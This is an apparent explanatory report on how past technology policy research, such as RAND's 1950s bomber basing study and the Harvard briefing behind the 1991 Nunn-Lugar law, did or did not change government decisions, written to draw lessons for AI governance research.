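# Which past technology policy research changed decisions, and why: lessons for AI governance research

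## What it means for research to change a decision

Policy research is the study of what governments should do about public problems. Universities, think tanks, and expert panels convened by governments and scientific academies produce it. Officials often turn to it when a subject is new and they have no experience with it. Researchers have advised governments on nuclear weapons since the 1940s, on genetic engineering since the 1970s, and on the internet and encryption since the 1990s. The latest addition is AI governance research, the study of how governments and companies should control the development and use of AI. Much of it is openly intended to change what governments decide.

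It is hard to tell whether policy research changes decisions. In the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss and two colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. Most of them spoke well of research, and 57% said that they consciously used social science in their jobs and gave some account of how. But only 7% could describe a specific use, as Weiss reported in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980). The other 50% talked about general direction, background and keeping up with the field. When the interviewers asked for the title of a useful study, 72% of the officials gave some answer, though some simply took a title from the bookshelf.

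Citations are also unevenly distributed. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database of papers from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental bodies. About 92% of the documents cited no scholarly work, and the rest contained 23.7 million references to it. Plenty of research reaches officials and some of it is cited, but there is little proof that a study changed a decision.

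### Three kinds of use

Weiss concluded that the officials had absorbed research, mixed it with everything else they knew, and lost track of where it came from. Anyone who counts only the occasions when a finding settles a pending question will therefore miss most of what research does. According to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, scholars now usually sort the uses of research into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic, a scheme that Weiss began and later writers, notably Pelz, extended. A hypothetical transport ministry that has to write rules for delivery drones can illustrate the differences.

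Instrumental use means that research directly shapes a specific decision. For example, a university laboratory might drop drones on crash-test dummies and find that any drone above two kilograms can fracture a skull. A ministry might then set its weight limit for drones at two kilograms because of those tests.

Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem, often years before any decision. For example, a ministry might have always thought of drones as a privacy problem. Over several years, its staff read articles and hear talks about how drone noise affects sleep. When they draft a drone rule, they restrict night flights, though none of them can name the articles they read.

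Symbolic use means officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made. For example, a minister might promise airlines a ban on drones near airports, and staff might then look for a study to cite in the press release.

These labels condense the seven meanings of research use that Weiss distinguished in a 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. What people now call symbolic use covers at least two of them. In one, a side in a hardened dispute uses findings as ammunition. In the other, an agency funds research for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as deflecting criticism or gaining academic allies who will defend its budget. Research used as ammunition can still change the outcome if it wins over a few undecided legislators, even when the legislator citing it had already picked a side and learned nothing from it. In *Evaluation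 for Decisions*, a 1987 address, Weiss thought evidence was most valuable when power is fairly evenly spread or important players have not yet taken a stand.

Conceptual use seems to be the most common. In an earlier article, Weiss found that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find solutions. A later study of health agencies, *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy*, found the same. It also found more instrumental than symbolic use, contrary to earlier work, but that result deserves little weight. *Looking both ways*, a 2018 review of ways to measure research impact, points out that officials may not admit to symbolic use or even notice it.

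Instrumental use is rare because it requires many conditions to be met. In Weiss's 1979 account, someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified which information is needed. The research must then fit the circumstances, give a clear and well-supported answer, arrive while officials are still considering the question, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss added that when studies do have a direct effect, it is usually on narrow, low-level decisions. For that reason alone, a claim that a report produced a major law deserves some suspicion.

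Conceptual influence is also not always good. Weiss warned that bad generalisations spread through the same channels as good ones, and that sensational work spreads further than careful work.

### Streams and windows

Weiss studied how officials use research. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a model to explain why governments take up a subject when they do. It has three streams that run mostly independently of one another. The first is problems, which are conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about, perhaps because of an accident or complaints about an existing programme. The second is the remedies that specialists propose, develop and pass around. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

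Researchers mostly work in the stream of remedies, which Kingdon compared to the "primeval soup" in which life began. Passages reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page describe specialists trying out ideas over lunch, circulating papers, testifying, and drafting bills, which they amend in response to reactions and propose again. Kingdon called this "softening up" and thought it could take years. The remedies need not address any current problem. Kingdon took this idea from an older theory of organisations, in which people have favourite solutions and look for issues to attach them to.

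A policy window is a short period in which change is possible because a problem, an available remedy and political will coincide. A crisis or a change of government can open one. Someone still has to bring the three together, and Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneur" for a person who takes a proposal to decision-makers and presses for it. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

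If Kingdon is right, a remedy usually has to exist before a policy window opens, because there is no time to develop one afterwards. His model also makes it harder to credit any one study with a decision. If several remedies were already available when a crisis sent officials looking for one, they might well have done much the same thing without that study by choosing a different remedy.

The model has known weaknesses. Signé (2026) notes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, that it was built to explain how subjects reach the agenda, and many that do never become policy. Herweg and colleagues therefore replace the single window with two, one in which a worked-out proposal emerges and a later one in which its backers need the votes to pass it. Birkland found that disasters do not reliably open windows; much depends on whether organised groups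 are ready to mobilise. Critics have also complained that the model is flexible enough to describe any outcome after the fact, so Cairney and Zahariadis proposed indicators that researchers could measure in advance, such as technical feasibility and the strength of organised opposition.

In work on AI, Signé cites an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology companies act in all three streams at once, by drawing attention to some problems over others, offering their own products as the remedy, and paying for both lobbying and research. If so, an outside researcher with a good proposal is competing with companies that do not have to wait for a policy window.

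### Networks of experts

Kingdon's entrepreneur is typically an individual with a proposal. Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, was more interested in epistemic communities, which are networks of experts whom others recognise as authorities on a problem. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined the members as sharing values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project to remedy the problem. The shared values and causal beliefs separate such a community from an ordinary profession such as economics, whose members share methods but disagree about what to do.

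When officials do not understand a technical problem, they cannot tell what their own interests are, so they ask people who seem to understand it. These experts describe the problem in a way that favours some responses over others. If members of the expert network then take posts in ministries and on advisory bodies, their view becomes part of how those institutions routinely work. Haas expected experts to have the most influence when officials regulate a subject for the first time and have no settled opinions about it, which is roughly the position of any government facing a new technology.

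Nuclear arms control is the standard example from technology policy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American network of experts with a key role in creating the shared international understanding that arms control was based on. The network was made up of several factions with common rivals, so it seems a community can have influence without agreeing on everything.

One study in the same special issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Haas concluded more broadly that networks of experts influence the form of a policy, while the distribution of power does much to determine how far governments follow them. The evidence on epistemic communities is also thinner than the concept's fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years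 Later*, complained that most later work looked narrowly at groups of scientists and examined single cases, and a single case offers no comparison with a place where the experts were absent.

### Why influence is hard to prove

The people who know most about a study's influence usually have a stake in it. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) notes that funders want value for money and increasingly ask researchers to demonstrate impact. Researchers respond with their own recollections, which can mislead even when they are honest, because an author remembers the meeting where an official nodded but never hears about the many held without them.

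Officials are not much better placed. Many of those Weiss interviewed did not think they made decisions. A draft of the questionnaire asked what decisions they made in their jobs, which caused so much discomfort that the team asked about their "main functions" instead. Policies often build up from small steps in many offices, and none of these steps looks like a choice at the time. Even when there is a clear moment of decision, such as a vote on a law, hundreds of legislators have different reasons for voting as they did.

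Counting citations does not solve these problems. Newson and colleagues tested whether citations could show research influence, using 86 documents about childhood obesity from the Australian state of New South Wales. Fewer than half cited any obesity research, and 28% of the documents were not public, so an automated search would have missed them. The documents mostly cited research to support an argument or a chosen solution, and often the team could not tell why a publication was cited or whether it had influenced anyone. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an older Australian study of injury compensation policy, which found that every reference was used to support the policy. This could happen because officials chose the policy first and looked for references later, or because they read the research, followed it and cited only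 what they had followed.

One of Weiss's officials was frank about the practice: "The one time where I give a damn about references is Congressional."

Counting citations can also understate influence. The New South Wales documents sometimes mentioned research without citing it, and conceptual use may leave no citation at all. Some fields also cite far less than others, and *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) acknowledges that this biases its method.

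### What counts as better evidence

A few field experiments have tested the effect of research by giving evidence to some officials and withholding it from others. Otherwise, investigators have to infer from the available record what officials would have decided without the research. Haas recommended identifying a network's members and their beliefs from early publications and testimony, tracing their contacts with decision-makers over time, and identifying the credible alternatives that their influence shut out. A careful investigator then tests rival explanations and compares governments that had such advisers with governments that did not.

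Dated documents are the first evidence to consider when judging whether a study changed a decision, because a cause has to precede its effect. If a memo shows that officials had already committed to a plan before the study existed, the study did not lead them to it. Distinctive wording is even better evidence. When a rule contains a definition or a number that only one group had proposed, coincidence is unlikely, though a hurried drafter may copy text from a study that had no part in the decision to have a rule. Votes that change after a briefing are good evidence if nothing else relevant happened that week, but usually something did.

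The most persuasive evidence that research changed a decision is a similar proposal that failed when it went to the same people without the research. Such comparisons are rare. One comes from 1991, when a plan by Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin to help secure Soviet nuclear weapons failed in Congress shortly before a similar one passed. Even a comparison like this is not conclusive, because circumstances can also change between the two attempts.

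### Four questions for nine cases

With these difficulties in mind, it is worth asking the same four questions about every case.

1. Who decided what? The answer should be a person or body with authority and an act with a date, such as a law, a rule, an order or a budget. A hearing or a friendly speech puts a subject on the agenda and decides nothing.
2. What did the decision-makers take from the research? They may have adopted a whole proposal, or one number, or just a way of describing the problem. This is also where instrumental use has to be told apart from the conceptual and symbolic kinds.
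3. What would have happened anyway? This is the counterfactual: what officials would probably have decided had the research not existed. Often the honest answer is that they would have acted, but later or in a different form.
4. Did it last? A rule that the next administration repeals, or that an agency never enforces, is a smaller achievement than it seemed on the day.

Seven of the nine cases concern earlier technologies: the basing of American nuclear bombers, the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources), the sale of synthetic DNA, encryption, the regulation of communications, and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). The other two concern export controls on AI chips and laws that impose duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models.

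All nine cases have an identifiable body of research, a government decision it may have influenced, and enough of a public record to compare the two. These requirements skew the sample, because research that visibly failed to matter leaves little to investigate, and research that slowly changes how people think rarely leads to a decision on a specific date. The nine cases therefore cannot show how often policy research succeeds. They are better suited to showing how it succeeded when it did, and where a famous success was weaker than its reputation.

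Most of the cases are also American. Kingdon based his model on the US federal government, where, as Cairney and Zahariadis observe, the president might raise a problem while the bureaucracy produces the range of solutions. In Washington, a researcher ignored by one committee or agency can try another. Where a cabinet controls both the agenda and the votes, researchers may have fewer bodies to approach, so lessons from Washington need checking before anyone applies them to such systems.

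## RAND's study of where to base nuclear bombers, 1951 to 1954

In the spring of 1951 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation how it should base its nuclear bombers overseas for the rest of the decade. RAND had begun in 1945 as an Army Air Forces research project. It became an independent non-profit company in 1948, but the Air Force remained its main client. The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would carry out a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

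RAND gave the question to Albert Wohlstetter, a 37-year-old consultant who had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory and helped run a company that failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. He first thought it was a routine logistics problem but changed his mind over a weekend, according to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a sympathetic collection of writings by him and his wife Roberta. He worked on it with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz.

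### The plan and its rivals

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), the study's final report, describes the plan the Air Force already had. Most of the force for 1956 to 1961 would consist of about 1,600 B-47s, medium jet bombers that could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. In peacetime, most of the force would be stationed at 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas (the body of the report gives 82). Roughly half would be operating bases, where bombers stayed between attacks, and the rest would be stops along the way. Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion for the 1952 fiscal year alone to build bases at home and abroad under this plan.

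The reason for going overseas was range. Soviet industrial targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the American bases, but only 350 to 3,000 from the overseas ones. Unfortunately, a base within easy reach of the Soviet Union is also within easy reach of Soviet bombers. The team therefore judged bases by four distances:

- to the targets
- to the best places to enter Soviet air defences
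- to the sources of supply in the United States
- to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack the base

They then worked out what it would cost to destroy the same Soviet targets under several basing systems, assuming Soviet bombers were attacking the bases.

RAND found that overseas operating bases were too vulnerable. Five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where warning would be short, and a few atomic bombs could destroy most of the aircraft on them. Moving the bases further back hardly helped, because Soviet medium bombers could still reach them and one bomb could wreck a base. Flying from the United States and refuelling in the air kept the bombers out of danger, but needed so many tanker aircraft that the campaign would cost 3.2 times as much as one with refuelling on the ground.

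The team preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and have them land briefly at simple refuelling bases abroad. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory, so an attacker would usually hit an empty airfield. Providing a refuelling base added about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s. Bombers based in the United States still needed warning of an attack. The team estimated that a Soviet attack committing 120 atomic bombs against Strategic Air Command could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers if warning was inadequate, but less than 20% if the bombers had time to take off. The team therefore also called for better radar coverage and faster evacuation.

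### A fortiori analysis

All of this depended on guesses about a future war. Nobody at RAND knew, for example, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956. Wohlstetter handled this uncertainty with a fortiori analysis, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". The analyst settles doubtful assumptions in favour of the plan that seems likely to lose. If that plan still loses, disputes about those assumptions don't change the result. In a passage that Zarate and Sokolski reproduce, Wohlstetter remarked that "bureaucrats exhibit enough inertia to make such a fortiori analyses possible", meaning that official plans are often bad enough to lose even when the assumptions favour them.

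Suppose an air force has 100 bombers and must choose between overseas and home bases. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Assumptions | Bombers surviving the first attack | Missions per survivor per week | Missions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases, best guess | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Overseas bases, generous | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Home bases, best guess | 85 | 1 | 85 |
| Home bases, harsh | 70 | 1 | 70 |

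On the best guesses, bombers based at home fly 85 missions and those based overseas fly 30, but a general who likes the overseas plan can dispute every number. So the analyst repeats the comparison with assumptions that favour overseas bases. More bombers survive overseas, they fly twice as often as those at home, and the home bases are more dangerous. The home force still flies more missions, 70 to 60, so the general now has to defend assumptions even more favourable to overseas bases. If the home force had flown only 50 missions under these assumptions, that would not have shown that overseas bases were better, and the analyst would have had to go back to defending the best guesses.

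The RAND team also made concessions to the case for overseas bases. Bombers based near their targets can attack more often, which mattered a great deal to the Air Force. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered the possibility that an overseas force could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force based at home. In the final report, Wohlstetter and colleagues tried a strike rate twice as high for overseas bombers. Home-based bombers with refuelling stops still destroyed targets faster for the same budget, because the overseas system required so much spending on supplies, defences and bombers that never got off the ground. The team also tried a fairly small Soviet attack, with 30 bombs instead of 120. This made overseas bases look better, but they were still more expensive than the preferred system.

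Such concessions address only the doubts the analyst thinks of. Most of the comparisons used Soviet industry as the only set of targets. The report acknowledged that overseas bases had an advantage when the task was to slow an advancing army, because the targets would change quickly.

### From report to war plan

RAND issued a Top Secret summary in March 1953. Many officers resisted its conclusions, and the team spent months briefing them. The historian Gregg Herken put the number of briefings at 92, and Wohlstetter repeated that figure without objection, though he disputed much else in Herken's account.

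Wohlstetter described what followed in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books. A committee of the Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, spent months reviewing a draft of the detailed report. Wohlstetter presented the work to the chief of staff and his deputies on the Air Force Council, who discussed it for several weeks. In October 1953 Strategic Air Command adopted the main recommendation in a new emergency war plan. The Council endorsed it in November and began to carry out several of the measures. The command tested the new method in exercises in 1954 and 1955.

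If this is right, the study is one of the clearest cases of instrumental use in policy research. The Air Force's question met most of Weiss's conditions for such use, and the researchers did not have to wait for a policy window because the Air Force had asked for their help.

But most of the chronology comes from Wohlstetter, who was writing three decades later to defend the study. Some earlier documents support him. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the follow-up study R-290, records that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952. It also cites an Air Staff committee's analysis of the basing study dated September 1953, a month before the new war plan. The Air Force, then, at least took the study seriously enough to review it formally.

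The final report of April 1954 is more modest than Wohlstetter's letter. In it, Wohlstetter and his colleagues wrote that the Air Force "appears to contemplate" operating "some" medium-bomber wings from the United States, and they dated this shift to early 1954, after both decisions described in the letter. They may have been discreet about their client's war plans. Or the Air Force may have adopted the recommendation gradually and only in part, and Wohlstetter may have later remembered the change as quicker and more complete than it was.

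The Air Force might also have moved in this direction without RAND. It already planned to keep its heavy bombers based in the United States and use overseas airfields as stops. The final report attributed the changes in the old plan to the growing Soviet stockpile. The Air Force's Joint Air Defense Board also began studying shelters for aircraft in 1952, according to Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's 2021 history of its air base research. R-290 lists several other studies that found Strategic Air Command vulnerable, including an Air Defense Command report from February 1953, a month before RAND's summary.

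However, the old plan was already funded and under way, and the Air Force had not abandoned it despite knowing about the danger. Without RAND's study, the Air Force would most likely have moved towards home bases more slowly, after spending more on overseas operating bases. RAND probably sped up the change and provided a complete alternative, which was easier to accept because it could use the overseas sites already planned.

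Wohlstetter claimed that the new system saved about $9 billion in 1953 dollars compared with the old one, which the Air Force never completed. The saving was probably not a cut in the bomber budget, because the final report said that the new system would need roughly as many bombers as the Air Force already planned to buy. It may instead be the extra amount that the old system would have cost to do the same damage.

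### Did the strategists matter?

Wohlstetter's letter was part of a quarrel over a book review by the British scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had advised commanders in the Second World War and later worked on British and NATO nuclear policy. Reviewing Herken's *Counsels of War* in July 1985, Zuckerman argued that civilian nuclear strategists had influenced public opinion but had little effect on policy. He also thought that Strategic Air Command had learned nothing new from the basing study. In November The New York Review of Books printed replies from Herken, Wohlstetter and the writer Thomas Powers, along with Zuckerman's response.

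Zuckerman admitted that he had never heard of the basing study before reading Herken, and that none of the responsible authorities had mentioned Wohlstetter to him in all his years of work on nuclear policy. This may be quite good evidence that Wohlstetter had little influence in London, but it is poor evidence about the study, which was classified and could not be distributed to foreigners.

Zuckerman had a stronger argument when he said that everyone knew airfields were vulnerable. Wohlstetter agreed that almost everyone knew bombers could be attacked on the ground. He replied that they did not know whether this particular force, with its planned bases and radar, could still do its job after an attack, or whether a different arrangement would do better for the money. Wohlstetter's reply is more convincing, because the Air Force knew its airfields were vulnerable and still planned to send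 most of its medium bombers to them.

Powers, by contrast, thought that the armed forces kept war planning to themselves, and that the strategists' "real influence was on Secretaries of Defense in desperate need of public language". William Kaufmann's career fits this description. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that draws on Kaufmann's papers, describes how he moved from RAND to the Pentagon in 1961 and wrote speeches, reports and memoranda for seven defence secretaries. Kaufmann called himself a "ghost-writer". Li argues that this work gave him considerable influence over policy, which is plausible, since a secretary who has given a speech is to some extent committed to what it says.

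Powers could be right about most strategists but wrong about the basing study. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), an official history based on Air Force archives, places the "golden age" of civilian strategists after 1953. Wohlstetter's team had finished most of its work by then, in secret and for military readers. Wohlstetter published nothing on strategy for the public for nearly eight years, until "The Delicate Balance of Terror" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. The basing study was also much narrower than the theories Zuckerman and Powers had in mind. It dealt with fuel, runways and warning times, and Weiss thought research most often has a direct effect on narrow questions like these.

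### R-290 and the locks on nuclear weapons

The follow-up study was more ambitious and had a more mixed reception. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen began it in 1953 and finished in September 1956. They asked whether American forces could still retaliate after a surprise attack by Soviet bombers or long-range missiles. RAND concluded that a force larger and better than the Soviet one could be nearly powerless if the Soviets struck first, because American bases were few and easily damaged, the radar network had gaps and the bombers took too long to take off. The report recommended some fifty measures, costing about 5% of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence.

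The Air Force eventually adopted many of the later study's recommendations. One was "Fail-Safe", a procedure in which bombers take off after an ambiguous warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they receive an explicit order to continue. Another was to put missiles in hardened underground silos. Zarate and Sokolski report that the earlier study's success made officials less inclined to dismiss this one, although Fail-Safe and some other measures took much longer to be accepted. Shelters for bombers, among the most important recommendations, seem to have fared worse. Vick and Ashby say that the measures finally chosen to protect the bombers were early warning, interceptor aircraft, dispersal and keeping part of the force on alert.

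RAND researchers also worked on the danger that an American nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without permission. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors to prevent a warhead from firing when it should not. Zarate and Sokolski credit Fred Iklé, a political scientist at RAND, and two colleagues, the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky, with developing the idea behind permissive action links. These are coded locks, used together with a rule that two people must agree to any sensitive operation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

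The claim that the memorandum produced the 1962 order is unproven. The order came afterwards and its remedy is similar, but four years separate them, and Iklé was taking part in a wider discussion of accidental detonation, so other people could have proposed locks or brought the idea to the White House. The order's scope also suggests a separate motive, since it applied to weapons in Europe, where the United States had to worry about what its allies might do with them as well as about accidents. Unlike the basing study, this case has no known series of briefings or formal review that connects the researchers to the decision. The memorandum was an early statement of the idea and probably helped make locks a familiar remedy.

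### What it costs to have a client

In *Strange Stability* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the Cold War science advisers and strategists who created arms control, and claimed to be restraining the arms race, were far less independent than they appeared. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson says they represented weapons contractors and other powerful military institutions, whose interests shaped their arguments. By his account, they always favoured more weapons research, dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify, and used the idea of "strategic stability", in which neither side is ever tempted to strike first, to justify policies they wanted for other reasons.

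Some of the conflicts of interest were personal. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay named after the book, retells Wilson's account of the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. The draft they submitted to *Scientific American* supported a weapon, but after heavy editing, the published article opposed it. The article made them models of the independent public scientist while both had contracts with weapons makers.

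The basing study does not fit the simplest version of this criticism. Wohlstetter told the Air Force that it could do the same job for less money, and in 1985 he cited that advice to answer the charge that strategists merely found excuses for buying more weapons. He and Wilson agree that practical questions came before theory. Wilson says that strategists discussed how to protect retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and Wohlstetter said that his theory of deterrence grew out of the basing study.

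Wilson's argument applies better to the questions that RAND did not examine. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with "problems of base choice, not bomber choice". They accepted the planned aircraft, and in most of their comparisons they took the destruction of Soviet industry as the goal. R-290 took no position on how many B-52 bombers the country needed. These limits were sensible for a study the Air Force had to be able to use, and they probably helped it succeed, but they also left the Air Force's most important assumptions largely unexamined. It would have been much harder to win support in those briefings for a recommendation to buy far fewer bombers or to negotiate them away.

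Working for the Air Force gave the team access to war plans, exercise results and experienced officers, and an outsider probably could not have done the study without them. In return, RAND had to accept secrecy. The final report remained classified until 1962, so for eight years only people with security clearance could check it, and many of them worked for the Air Force, whose plans it discussed. When the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate and a founder of operational research, attacked RAND's strategic work in about 1961, he could not have read the basing study, as Wohlstetter later pointed out.

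## Securing Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991

In 1991 Ashton Carter, a physicist by training, directed Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, where a small team was studying what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart. Unlike RAND, Carter had no client in the armed forces; a private foundation paid for the work. Harvard published it on 21 November. Three weeks later President George H. W. Bush signed a law that let the Pentagon spend $400 million on helping the Soviet Union secure and destroy those weapons.

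### The coup and the first plan

In August 1991 opponents of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held him captive for three days in a failed coup. Afterwards the country looked likely to break up. It had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, and the long-range ones were based in four republics: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The new danger was leakage more than deliberate attack. Unpaid soldiers might sell a warhead, a faction might seize one, or weapons scientists might go to work for another government.

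Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest during the coup. He said in an interview with Budjeryn (*Sen. Sam Nunn*, 2017) that Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet defence analyst, telephoned and urged him to come to Moscow. Nunn spent about three days there. He asked Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity, but Gorbachev did not answer.

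By 28 August, Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, had a plan to move $1 billion from the defence budget into emergency aid, reasoning that a hungry winter could bring chaos to a nuclear power. *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Newman 2001), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews in Washington, traces the plan's history. Nunn added money for transporting, storing and dismantling weapons. He and Aspin inserted their joint plan into the annual defence bill while House and Senate negotiators were reconciling their versions, so neither chamber had debated it.

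Nunn and Aspin proposed their plan at a very bad time. The American economy was in recession, and in early November a Democrat who had campaigned on domestic problems beat Bush's former attorney general, who had expected to win, in a Senate race in Pennsylvania. Senator Alfonse D'Amato of New York complained that the plan played "Santa Claus to the Soviet Union". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, called it foolish, although by Aspin's account Cheney had helped to draft it. On 13 November Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan, fearing that opponents would otherwise block the whole defence bill.

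### The Harvard study

*Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991), by Carter, Steven Miller, Kurt Campbell and Charles Zraket, described how the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons and how revolution, secession or civil disorder could break that control. Earlier work on accidental nuclear war had mostly dealt with the weapons and the technology around them. At a 2016 ceremony reported in the Department of War's *Carter*, Carter explained that he thought this work had missed that command and control is also a human organisation, which cannot stay intact while the society around it disintegrates. Guards have to be paid, and officers have to know whose orders count. Coded locks of the kind Kennedy ordered in 1962 would not solve this problem, because the team judged that even fairly advanced locks would only delay a group that had obtained a weapon.

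The authors recommended that the United States pay for a joint programme with the Soviet authorities, or whoever succeeded them, to bring the arsenal under safe control. They wrote that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. Carter told the newspaper that the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year without help and would need seven years to get through the 15,000 they had to destroy. Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, also gave a group of senators the figure of 15,000 that autumn, but added "plus or minus 5,000", which means the work could take five to ten years at Carter's rate.

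These calculations show how long the weapons would be around, but not how likely anyone was to steal one. Some well-informed people were less worried than Carter. Jack Matlock, who had just served as ambassador in Moscow, told the Senate in September that no republic except Russia had shown any wish to have nuclear weapons. Later events fit Carter's view better. In March 1992 Ukraine's president suspended the return of short-range weapons to Russia for several weeks, and Kazakhstan stayed deliberately vague about its intentions until that June.

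### Twelve days in November

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects participants' accounts of what happened next. On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, David Hamburg brought Carter to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Hamburg was president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the foundation that had funded the study. Also present were William Perry of Stanford University and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, who were working on related questions with Carnegie funding.

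Carter briefed the senators and learned that their staff were already working on a similar plan. After the meeting, he stayed to draft a bill with three of the aides, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs.

On 21 November Nunn and Lugar invited about sixteen senators from both parties to breakfast, where Carter repeated his briefing. Nunn and Lugar then asked for support and got it, though some senators had reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Carter and Perry later wrote that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. The senators presented the plan to reporters the same day as a national security measure, not foreign aid.

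The White House was still lukewarm about the measure. Before the Senate vote, Robert Byrd, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, asked whether the president supported it. Bob Dole, the Republican leader and one of its sponsors, replied, "We do not yet know." The Senate passed it on 25 November by 86 votes to 8, as an amendment to an unrelated bill on a European arms treaty. The House agreed by voice vote, and negotiators cut the sum from $500 million to $400 million. Bush signed the law on 12 December.

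### The grants behind the briefing

Carter could get two senators to listen within a week because they already knew him. Carnegie had started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, a year after Hamburg became Carnegie's president. The programme paid for research on arms control and for regular meetings between American and Soviet scholars and officials. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to Brookings between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With this support, Steinbruner, Carter and Perry worked on what they called "cooperative security", the idea that rival powers can make each other safer by opening their arsenals to inspection and reducing them together. By the time of the coup, they had already worked out most of a remedy, as Kingdon's model would require.

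The foundations also paid for researchers and legislators to spend time together, at dinners in Washington and week-long seminars for members of Congress. Hamburg, Perry and Steinbruner met regularly with Nunn and Lugar on a small steering committee on nuclear proliferation. Nunn recalled that Carnegie had sponsored the Budapest conference from which he flew to Moscow.

Nunn was alarmed about Soviet weapons before he heard Carter's briefing, and had warned about them in print in 1990. This weakens the usual argument for the study's influence, but it weakens the case for the grants much less, since Carnegie had been bringing Nunn together with American and Soviet experts for years. A casebook on foundations that Soskis quotes says it would be a gross oversimplification to draw a straight line from the grants to the law, but it credits the foundations with shaping the research and helping to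 arrange the meeting.

### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Congress rejected the first plan, a few senators heard the Harvard briefing, and within two weeks a similar plan passed easily. Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change of opinion they had ever seen in the Senate. Soskis notes that several accounts treat the first plan as a kind of scientific control, showing what Congress did without the briefing. Soskis concludes that Nunn might well have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

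Comparing the two plans gives weaker evidence of the briefing's effect than it seems to. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against the first plan changed their votes, but if Newman is right that its sponsors withdrew it without a floor debate, there were probably no votes to change. Nobody knows how the Senate would have voted on 13 November. The two plans also differed in many ways besides the briefing.

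| | Nunn-Aspin | Nunn-Lugar |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Amount | $1 billion | $500 million, later $400 million |
| Contents | Weapons, food aid, housing for officers, environmental clean-up | Weapons, with food aid in a separate measure |
| Main argument | Partly humanitarian | American security |
| Route | Inserted during House-Senate negotiations | Amendment on the Senate floor |
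| Harvard briefing beforehand | No | Yes |

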